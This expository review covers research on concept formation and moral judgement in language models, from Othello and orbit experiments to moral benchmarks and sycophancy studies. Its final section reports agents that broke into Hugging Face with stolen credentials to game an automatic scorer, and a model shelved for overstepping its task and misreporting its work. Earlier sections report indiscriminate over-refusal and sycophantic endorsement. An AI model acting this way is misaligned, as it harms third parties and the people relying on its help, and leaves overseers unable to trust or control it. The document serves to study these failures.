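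Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if the network had found something like this law, a little extra training should be enough for it to predict the force. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it estimated the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

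A similar test on Othello used new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. It measured how consistently a network gave the same answer to different lists of moves that led to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and one with no earlier training scored 0.71. The trained one was worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

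This experiment and the one that edited the board measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A network can use its board to choose moves and still fail to use it for a new task. Vafa and colleagues found that when a network reconstructed the wrong board, that board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one, and the original training had only required the network to get the legal moves right. The extra training may also have disrupted structure that was already there.

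Vafa described another case to the Harvard Gazette. A model trained on routes through Manhattan gave accurate directions 99% of the time, but the map implied by its answers included jumps across Central Park and roads that don't exist.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit network's design had limited what it learned. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and did so only roughly. Its input also covered a long stretch of orbit. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, added noise during training to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network received.

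With 100 past positions, probes found the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the force was almost perfect (0.999) and the ellipse less so. There is a good reason for this. From the last two positions, the next one is approximately

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + (rₜ − rₜ₋₁) + aΔt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt is the time between observations. A network that sees only two positions therefore needs something like the force to make a good prediction, whereas one that sees a long arc can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

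Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can acquire information about force, but because they relied on probes, they did not show that it uses this information. Their problem was also easier, since the pull of the sun was the same in every simulation, while Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. The networks that saw 100 positions made the better long-range predictions, so a developer who selected for accuracy would have kept these networks, which encoded ellipses, and discarded the ones that encoded forces.

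*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output but differ inside. Visitors to a website had bred pictures, each produced by a small network, by picking the ones they liked over many generations. Kumar and colleagues took a network that had been bred to draw a skull, used ordinary training to make another network produce the same picture, and then changed individual weights in both. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth, while changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts. That large language models are disordered in this way is a hypothesis, and the skull result may not apply to them, because training a network to draw a single picture does little to make it learn what a mouth is.

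### Whether different networks find the same concepts

If training kept leading to the same concepts, developers could rely on them without understanding how training produces them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested something like this, that models are converging on a shared picture of the reality behind their data. They compared many image and text models and found that more capable models agreed more about which things resemble each other, even when one model handled images and the other text, though the agreement was still far from complete.

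The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had earlier proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world lends itself to certain ways of summarising it, so very different minds will end up with many of the same concepts. He hoped this would make it easier to point an AI at things people value, because the AI would already have concepts matching human ones.

The Othello experiments offer some support for this. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated them with several newer language models, and Beckmann and Queloz report that the models, despite their different designs, had strikingly similar internal representations of the board.

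Other results count against any general rule. Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on modular addition sometimes learn a procedure called "pizza", which differs from the "clock" procedure that Nanda and colleagues described. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that a single network can contain several procedures at once. *Emergent World Representations* reports very different representations in two Othello networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. The orbit networks of Liu and colleagues tended to represent either forces or ellipses, depending on how much of the preceding orbit they received as input.

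So networks may converge when their tasks and designs allow only one good solution, and diverge when they allow several. Two networks can also represent the same things as similar but compute their answers differently, so a match in what they represent as similar is weak evidence that they share a concept in any fuller sense.

### From finding a concept to producing one

On a model-based account of understanding, the edited Othello board and the addition circuit are good evidence that training can produce the right kind of internal structure, which counts against the view that no neural network could have it. They are much weaker evidence that anyone has a method for producing it, because in both cases the researchers trained the network first and then had to find out what it had learned.

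For addition modulo 113, researchers have since come close to a method. Another team can follow the same recipe, the result works on new sums, and an intervention can confirm which procedure the network uses. Nobody has checked more than a small part of a large language model this thoroughly. Steering a feature doesn't provide a method either, because it can only strengthen or weaken what the model has already learned in training.

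Liu and colleagues came closer to producing a chosen representation. They limited the network to two past positions so that it would represent forces. But they could do this only because physicists already knew that Newton's law needs no more than two positions, and knew which quantity to look for afterwards. Nobody knows the corresponding facts about "promise" or even "inside".

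## Tests of moral judgement in language models

Researchers can test whether a model understands "inside" because people agree about which objects are inside which. Value judgements are harder to mark because there is often no accepted answer. People agree much less, for example, about who should get the last bed in an intensive care unit. Even where people agree on a moral question, a correct answer may show only that the model has learned what people say.

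### Performance and competence

The philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, addressed this problem in *Nature* in February 2026. They want to test moral competence, the capacity to give acceptable answers for the right reasons, and not just moral performance. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, they distrust existing tests because experts wrote the usual questions for people, and language models have been trained on both the questions and the commentary on them. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish press article about the same work, compares such a model to a pupil who copies a classmate's exam. Text that looks like moral reasoning may come from memory or from a statistical shortcut, which the team calls the facsimile problem.

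A second obstacle is that many considerations can bear on one case, and the context determines which of them matter. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent judge has to take account of the party and ignore irrelevant details, such as the day of the week.

Moral standards also vary between cultures. The team doesn't think a clever question can solve this problem, and suggests that it may take a global initiative to develop separate tests for different cultures.

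They propose addressing the facsimile problem with adversarial tests, which use cases that are likely to cause a particular mistake and are too unusual to have come up often in training. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child will be the half-sibling of the man who raises it, which sounds like incest, but no relatives have had sex with each other. A model that condemns the donation as incest has probably reacted to words associated with a taboo.

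Changing a few details makes this kind of test more precise. *Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives two versions of a similar story. In one, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's consent and full disclosure. The family relationships are the same in both, so a model that judges by the relevant considerations has to distinguish the cases by the deception and the missing consent.

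Joshua May, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that current systems are much closer to some aspects of moral competence than most people believe.

### Moral verdicts and admired advice

Delphi was an early attempt to train a neural network to give moral verdicts. Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented it in 2021 and described it again in a journal article in 2025. It was trained to predict the verdicts people gave on short descriptions of conduct, but that objective alone does not settle how Delphi reached its answers.

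General-purpose models later gave moral advice without such special training. Zhu and Lazar report that Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. May told UAB Reporter that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*.

Ratings of a model's moral advice depend on the readers as well as the model. In *A moral Turing test*, 153 participants read answers to moral dilemmas, some written by people and some by two old models from the GPT-3.5 family. They identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time, and did not prefer the human answers overall. They agreed less with an answer if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. The length of an answer and its typing errors also influenced them. An expert's reputation normally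 rests on more than a reader's impression of a few paragraphs, so a high rating for moral advice is weak evidence that the adviser weighed the moral considerations.

### Finding the considerations in a case

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that most evaluations check whether a model's verdict matches people's verdicts on tidy, prepared cases. Someone who has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already decided which facts matter, and that may be the hardest part of the task.

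Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) therefore asked for the reasoning as well as the verdict. People and models analysed the same 12 cases in four stages: they identified the morally relevant facts, connected these to reasons, built an argument and recommended an action. Human judges, who did not know who had written what, compared the analyses in pairs and rated the models' work at least as highly as people's. The models tended to do worse relative to people when the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases. Twelve cases are too few to support firm conclusions, as Lazar acknowledges, and style may have swayed the judges.

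His group followed this with 1,000 computer-generated cases. Each model listed the relevant facts of a case twice, first from a clean version and then from one with distractions, such as a surrounding chat transcript. The two lists largely agreed for capable models, while a very small model did badly on the versions with distractions. Agreement shows that a model's lists were stable, but not that they were right, because the second list was compared only with the model's own first list. Lazar also acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

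MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to an external standard. Professional philosophers wrote marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, usually 10 to 30 for each, covering the considerations and reasoning steps that a good analysis should include. The best models' free-form analyses met roughly 60% to 75% of the criteria. In *MoReBench* (2026), which presents the benchmark, Handoko, Siegel and Lee write that language models do not fundamentally understand the values people project onto them.

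Zhu and Lazar replied that nobody knows whether 70% is a poor score, because no philosopher sat the same test. The philosophers had written criteria, while the models had written essays. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria too, and measured how much of the philosophers' content these contained. The results on 100 cases, as percentages, were:

| Model | Philosophers' content in the model's criteria | Score for the model's free-form analysis |
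|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

They also counted the considerations that only one side had included. Across 11 models, and on cases chosen because they seemed to favour the philosophers, they found 5,748 that only a model had included and 2,542 that only the philosophers had. 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

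The marking therefore caused some of the low scores. But the new measure may also mislead. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing criteria but trailed it by more than 18 points in free-form analysis. A long list of considerations will probably include most of what a philosopher thought of, even if the model that wrote it has no idea which ones matter most. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer are different tasks, and they think further training could close the gap. Language models did the marking in both studies.

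Written cases may also overstate the models' ability. On EgoNormia, a test that uses first-person video, models that process images scored far below people at judging what physical and social norms require. Lazar thinks its multiple-choice questions were often ambiguous. His group has annotated 190 clips for a replacement, but has no human result to compare the models with.

### Responses to irrelevant changes

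A model that lists the right considerations may still base its verdict on something else. Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues (2026) found incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. This result and Lazar's finding that models pick out much the same facts despite distractions can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The potemkin experiments showed a similar gap between defining a concept and applying it.

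Models' answers also depend on the form of the question. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a short open reply. OKDIARIO reports that changing the order of the sentences, or the label for the same case, can also change a model's answer.

Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that language models show some human biases more strongly than people do. One is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Philosophers disagree about whether this is always a mistake, since many think that killing is worse than letting die. But models that exaggerate the bias are not predicting people's judgements accurately.

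A competent judge must also respond to changes that do matter. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali tested this with requests for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no authority, and in those cases helping would have harmed nobody. In the control cases, refusing would have been right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. xAI's Grok helped with the harmless requests but also with many that were obviously harmful. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better.

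The GPT models would have scored very well on a test of only the harmful requests, and Grok would have scored better than them on a test of only the harmless ones. Neither result would have shown that a model's answers depended on whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. Lazar attributes the indiscriminate refusals to the later stages of training, not to a lack of ability.

### Whether models rank values consistently

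Suppose a model compares three acts in pairs and rates which is morally worse. The acts are making civilians watch soldiers die (a failure of care), destroying an ally's tank (a breach of loyalty) and destroying a temple (a violation of sanctity). It rates making civilians watch as worse than destroying the tank, destroying the tank as worse than destroying the temple, and destroying the temple as worse than making civilians watch. These judgements form a cycle, so no ranking or numerical score of wrongness can fit all three.

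Judgements are transitive if they contain no circles, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used transitivity to test for moral competence in *Do large language models rank moral values?* A model that weighs values against each other on a single scale will give transitive judgements, but so will one that ranks acts alphabetically, so transitivity does not show that a model is weighing values.

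The researchers tested five models on the 21 possible pairs of seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, loss of liberty, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violation of sanctity. They used six groups of one-sentence examples, from the most to the least severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model. The model had to reply with "1" or "2", and they recorded the probability it gave to each.

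They applied three standards:

- **One ranking.** The more likely answer in every pair has to fit a single ranking. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
- **One firm ranking.** Every answer must also have a probability of at least 90%. Only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
- **A mixture of rankings.** The probabilities have to be ones that a model could produce by switching between several consistent rankings. 13 sets passed.

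The last standard allows for a model that represents several moral outlooks. Suppose it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, with the worst act first. It will then call A worse than B two-thirds of the time, B worse than C two-thirds of the time, and C worse than A two-thirds of the time. The overall pattern is circular although each ranking is consistent. Not every pattern can arise like this. Write P(A,B) for the probability that the model calls A worse than B. A mixture must satisfy

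P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

for any three acts. The example just manages it (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1), but probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would give 1.3, and no mixture could produce them.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the pattern of circles in 26 of 30 comparisons, even though the order is morally irrelevant. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other.

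Some of these standards are strict. A single circle among the 35 possible trios makes a set fail, and swapping two neighbours on a list of seven counts as a different ranking. If a model had chosen at random in each pair, only about one set in 416 would have fitted a ranking (7!/2²¹), so 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. People's moral judgements also change with order and wording, and Wasson and colleagues did not test whether they change less than models' judgements do.

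The models had to answer with their reasoning switched off because the method relies on the probabilities of the first token. Claude could not be tested, since its developer does not provide those probabilities. Models that reason before they answer sometimes reach different conclusions, and nobody has run this test on them.

### What averaging can hide

Many studies average a model's answers before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues did this, four of the five models passed both the one-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people had in an earlier study. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

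Invented numbers show how this can happen. The figures are the percentages of the time that a model calls the first act worse than the second:

| | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Second set | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Average | 65 | 55 | 65 |

Both sets are circular, in opposite directions, but their average gives the consistent ranking A, B, C. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the model has settled moral views.

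Averaging can be justified when a model favours whichever option comes first, because averaging over the two orders cancels that bias and may reveal a real preference. Averaging over different examples is harder to defend, because a mild insult to a leader may deserve a different place in the ranking from a severe one. Lazar raises a related puzzle about models whose single answers vary but converge over many samples. It is not obvious whether such a model is incompetent or whether the converged answer is its real one.

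The same difficulty affects the best-known claim that models have coherent values. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) repeatedly made models choose between pairs of statements. According to Lazar, the resulting preferences obeyed the basic axioms of rationality, so a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, could represent them.

Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury tested those preferences more closely. They took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, increasing one feature in steps. One set might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. When asked about versions of the same statement, the models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. The researchers then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, for a total of 420,000 choices per model. If a model prefers saving ten lives to saving one, it should also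 choose saving ten more often than saving one when the alternative is, say, a new public library.

The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a base model scored 10%. Lazar describes the score as the share of violations, but he treats higher scores as better, so it must be the share of cases without a violation. Later training evidently makes preferences much more coherent, though less so than Mazeika's result suggested. Some of the remaining violations may be noise. With 20 choices, a statement that would win half the time in the long run will often win 40% or 60%, which is enough to put neighbouring versions in the wrong order.

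Models were more coherent on topics that their alignment training probably covered. Lazar suspects that this training gives a model a stable character that doesn't extend far beyond familiar topics, and his group plans to test this. Such a limit would matter a great deal for value judgement, because no one can rely on stored opinions in unfamiliar cases.

### Moral judgement inside the network

A model's answers alone do not show whether its verdict came from the moral content of a case, so researchers have looked for the parts of the network that influence moral verdicts, and some have called those parts moral. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, point out that this label may be wrong. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, asks for a judgement of conduct and contains the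 word "morally". A part of the network that affects the model's next word could be responding to any of these.

To separate moral judgement from other kinds of evaluation, the team wrote pairs of short phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, that differ in one to three tokens. Some pairs differed morally, and others differed by another standard, such as good manners, prudence, taste or sound evidence. A third group described good or bad things without judging anyone's conduct. The team kept 227 pairs after five people who did not know the intended categories rated them. It then presented each pair with and without the word "morally" to 14 open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion weights.

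In each model, the researchers had already found ten attention heads that strongly influenced moral verdicts. Attention heads are small parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers measured a head's influence by copying its output from one phrase into the processing of its partner and seeing how far the answer moved. If the ten heads specialised in morality, they should account for a larger share of the total effect on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the two shares were equal (a ratio of 1.00). Without it, the heads' share was slightly smaller on moral pairs than on the others (a ratio of 0.90).

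These heads therefore belong to a general mechanism for evaluation. They also responded to good and bad things happening to a person when nobody had done anything wrong. On 400 moral scenarios from ETHICS, an older benchmark, removing these heads reduced the difference between a model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

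The shared heads do not establish that the models lack moral judgement. Psychologists disagree about whether people have separate machinery for morality or judge it with a general capacity for evaluation. If people use a general capacity, the shared heads are no evidence that the models differ from them.

Two other results are less favourable. The team had used sparse autoencoders to find features that seemed to detect moral content, but these mostly responded to the word "morally" or "ethically". The models could also tell which standard a pair involved, agreeing with the human raters 81% to 92% of the time, but this information had little effect on their verdicts. Liga and colleagues tried removing it, or replacing it with another standard's, in eight models. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by only 2% to 11%. A model may not need to classify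 mocking a child as a moral matter to represent it as bad, but someone who thinks that moral reasons differ in kind from reasons of etiquette would expect the classification to affect the verdicts more.

### When models mix kinds of goodness

If a model uses the same machinery to judge different kinds of goodness, it might confuse them. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found such confusions in some models. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very good to very bad, each in four versions with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. For example, "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" describes a good deed in bad English. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost independent, with a correlation of 0.05.

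Several models tended to give higher grammar ratings to sentences about acts they rated as more moral. The correlation between the grammar and moral ratings was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B, but the closed commercial models tested showed no such effect. Qwen rated the grammar of two correct sentences on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to one about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about funding clean water.

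A test using prices gave a similar result. The researchers mentioned a cheap or an expensive object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist while the speaker donated a kidney. Qwen's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with morality and only 0.24 with the actual prices. This time some commercial models were affected too, including GPT-5.4 nano, whose ratings correlated at 0.46 with morality and 0.60 with the prices.

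The models rated sentences as less grammatical when their content was immoral, but bad grammar hardly affected their moral ratings, and Qwen's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. The study therefore shows that moral goodness influenced judgements to which it was irrelevant, not that these models judge morality badly. Larger models were no less prone to this than smaller ones, and a check indicated that the effect was not due to how common the sentences' wording was.

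Cho and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal activity that distinguished good deeds from bad ones. When they intervened on that direction, the confusion with grammar and price went away, so the moral information was helping to cause it. Qwen2.5 7B was also among the models in which Liga and colleagues found the general evaluation mechanism. That mechanism may contribute to the confusion, but neither study tested the connection.

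### Telling judgement from prediction

A program that only looks up the results of an opinion survey will fail on unfamiliar cases. A system that predicts people's verdicts well is much harder to detect, because those verdicts change with the relevant details. It would distinguish the two sperm-donation stories and ignore the day of the week. It could pass every adversarial test even if its only aim were to say what people would say.

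One response is that no system could do this for truly new cases without working through the considerations that move people. It would then have the reasoning part of value judgement and could lack only the commitment to act on it. That is plausible, but a model might also succeed by adjusting the answer to a similar case in its training data, and a high score does not show which method it used.

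Researchers could get better evidence from cases where predicting what most people would say and judging what is right should give different answers. They could ask a model the two questions separately, then change a morally relevant fact that most people overlook. A system that judges for itself should change its view of what is right but not its forecast of public opinion. Researchers could also alter the model's internal representations. If changing its representation of majority opinion alters its verdict on what is right, and changing its representation of the harm does not, the verdict is a prediction of what most people would say.

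None of the experiments described here did this. Liga and colleagues' experiment comes closest in its study of a model's internal workings, because it traces verdicts to particular parts of a network, but it compared moral standards with other standards, not with public opinion. Wasson and colleagues tested a condition that value judgement must meet, at least if it consists in ranking wrongs. Failing the test counts against a model, but a model that perfectly predicted the judgements of one consistent person would pass.

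The hardest part of the missing experiment would be choosing facts that most people wrongly overlook, because that again requires an agreed answer. Researchers could take some from history. For example, they could train a model only on writing from a period when most authors accepted slavery, and test whether it condemned slavery because of the suffering those authors described. If it did, it could not simply be predicting the majority view, but the researchers would still have to rule out that it had learned to condemn slavery from the few authors who dissented.

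## Value judgement in systems now in use

When a student asks a chatbot for career advice, any useful answer will give some weight to money, personal fulfilment or their family's expectations, even though the question is not a moral one. Records of ordinary use can show how a model makes such choices when nobody designed the question as a test.

### Values in ordinary conversations

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic randomly sampled 700,000 real conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They used a language model to remove those in which Claude's answers rested mainly on facts, which left 308,210 (44%) that called for more interpretation. Human reviewers checked a sample of the model's decisions and found 94% of them accurate.

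The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence a response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values in the remaining conversations. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and Claude suggested using it to learn new skills, the label might be "professional growth".

This produced 3,307 different labels. The most common were "helpfulness", in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%), followed by "clarity" and "thoroughness". Most of these are standards of good service more than moral values. Rarer labels depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude therefore adapted the considerations it raised to the case, but a system that only predicted what a good adviser would say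 would do the same.

The team also classified how Claude responded to the values that users expressed. It supported them in 42.7% of the conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, suggested a different perspective in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4% (mildly in 2.4%, strongly in 3.0%). Users expressed no clear values in the rest, so Claude resisted in about 8% of the conversations where they did. Strong resistance tended to occur when users wanted harmful or explicit material, and the values it opposed included "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism".

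These figures do not show whether Claude resisted too often or too rarely, because the study did not establish how often resistance was justified. Claude may also have refused some requests because it was trained to turn down requests of that kind, with little weighing of the particular case.

Anthropic was studying its own product with its own model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in the conversations because it was trained to be helpful. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time, but several labels can fit the same answer, and a different model might have chosen others. Anthropic published the labels and their frequencies, but the conversations are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. A developer also has an interest in finding that its training worked. However, the team reported some embarrassing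 labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality". Most of these appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, and they helped the team find users who might have been getting around Claude's training.

When users expressed values, Claude repeated those values back to them in 20.1% of the exchanges in which it was supportive and 1.2% of those in which it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was a suitable response to the user or sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

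### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy using human advisers as a less flattering baseline. The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of personal questions and statements, and had a language model check whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do.

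The first collection contained 3,027 general requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. This seems to mean 48 percentage points, since The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that individual models were between 38 and 55 points above the human rate. On that reading, the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time on average. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, is easy to misread as a rise from 39% to about 58%.

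These rates cover only replies that clearly took a side. For a typical model, those were 885 of the 3,027, so the 87% does not mean that models endorsed nearly everyone who asked for advice.

The second collection came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts in which the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The human figure is 0% because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict, though individual readers may well have disagreed with it. The third collection described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

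In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that the human answers probably reflect American norms, so a model that disagrees with Reddit is not always wrong. Still, it is hard to believe that so many of these users were in the right, particularly those who described forgery.

The result also complicates the idea that language models are good at predicting moral verdicts. A model's verdict would depend on whose values it was predicting. One predicting the majority's view should have agreed with the forum, but one predicting what the person asking would like to hear would often agree with that person instead.

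Cheng and colleagues then studied the effect of such advice in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the human consensus. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The changes below are differences between people who received sycophantic advice and those who did not.

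| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with the tone of the reply varied | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

These effects did not change significantly when the reply had a warmer tone or when participants believed a person had written it. The experiments measured participants' intentions immediately after they read or chatted, and did not track whether they later apologised.

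In the earlier version, Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. An adviser that leaves this person out has made a mistake before it weighs the interests involved, because some of those interests are missing.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on people's preferences may therefore reward the worse adviser. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, so they showed that an incentive for sycophancy exists, but not that it caused the 11 models' behaviour. Developers have since released other models, which may be more or less sycophantic.

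### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it carry out a task in many steps. Its judgements show in what it does as well as what it writes. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a large number of agents could exploit flaws in software. During the test, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

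METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

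Each agent had instructions to exploit one particular flaw in a target program. Many could not, because their tasks were faulty and had no solution. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, hoping to get a pass they had not earned. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents.

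The agents wrote out their reasoning, and many recognised that the attack was not part of their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to join. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against interfering with Hugging Face's running machines. A third proposed to the other agents that it email a researcher for access to data, but dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulating a person. But of 533 agents already exchanging messages before the attack, over 90% joined it. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did.

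The agents showed more consideration for each other. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information that others could use. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chances. It wrote that its gut was against this, but that fairness and the benefit to the others were reasons to go ahead. These are recognisable moral considerations, though the agents rarely gave Hugging Face's interests similar weight. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so their apparent loyalty may be a trained habit.

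Two months later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its own work. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name.

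The new model was also less inclined to stop before a task was finished. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had become worse at staying within its limits. OpenAI's check was therefore good enough to stop the release, but the company had no procedure that reliably prevented the problem.

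### Failing to judge, or judging and acting anyway

An agent that does something wrong may not have recognised that it was wrong, or may have recognised it and acted anyway. In the first case, developers would need to improve its moral reasoning. In the second, better reasoning might change nothing, because the fault would lie in how its judgements affect its actions.

The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence that they knew their behaviour was unintended. METR found that they often said so, and found no case in which an agent had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6.1 was based, gave a similar result. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity scenarios with OpenAI's usual safeguards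 off. It carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an act was outside the permitted scope but went ahead because the act seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

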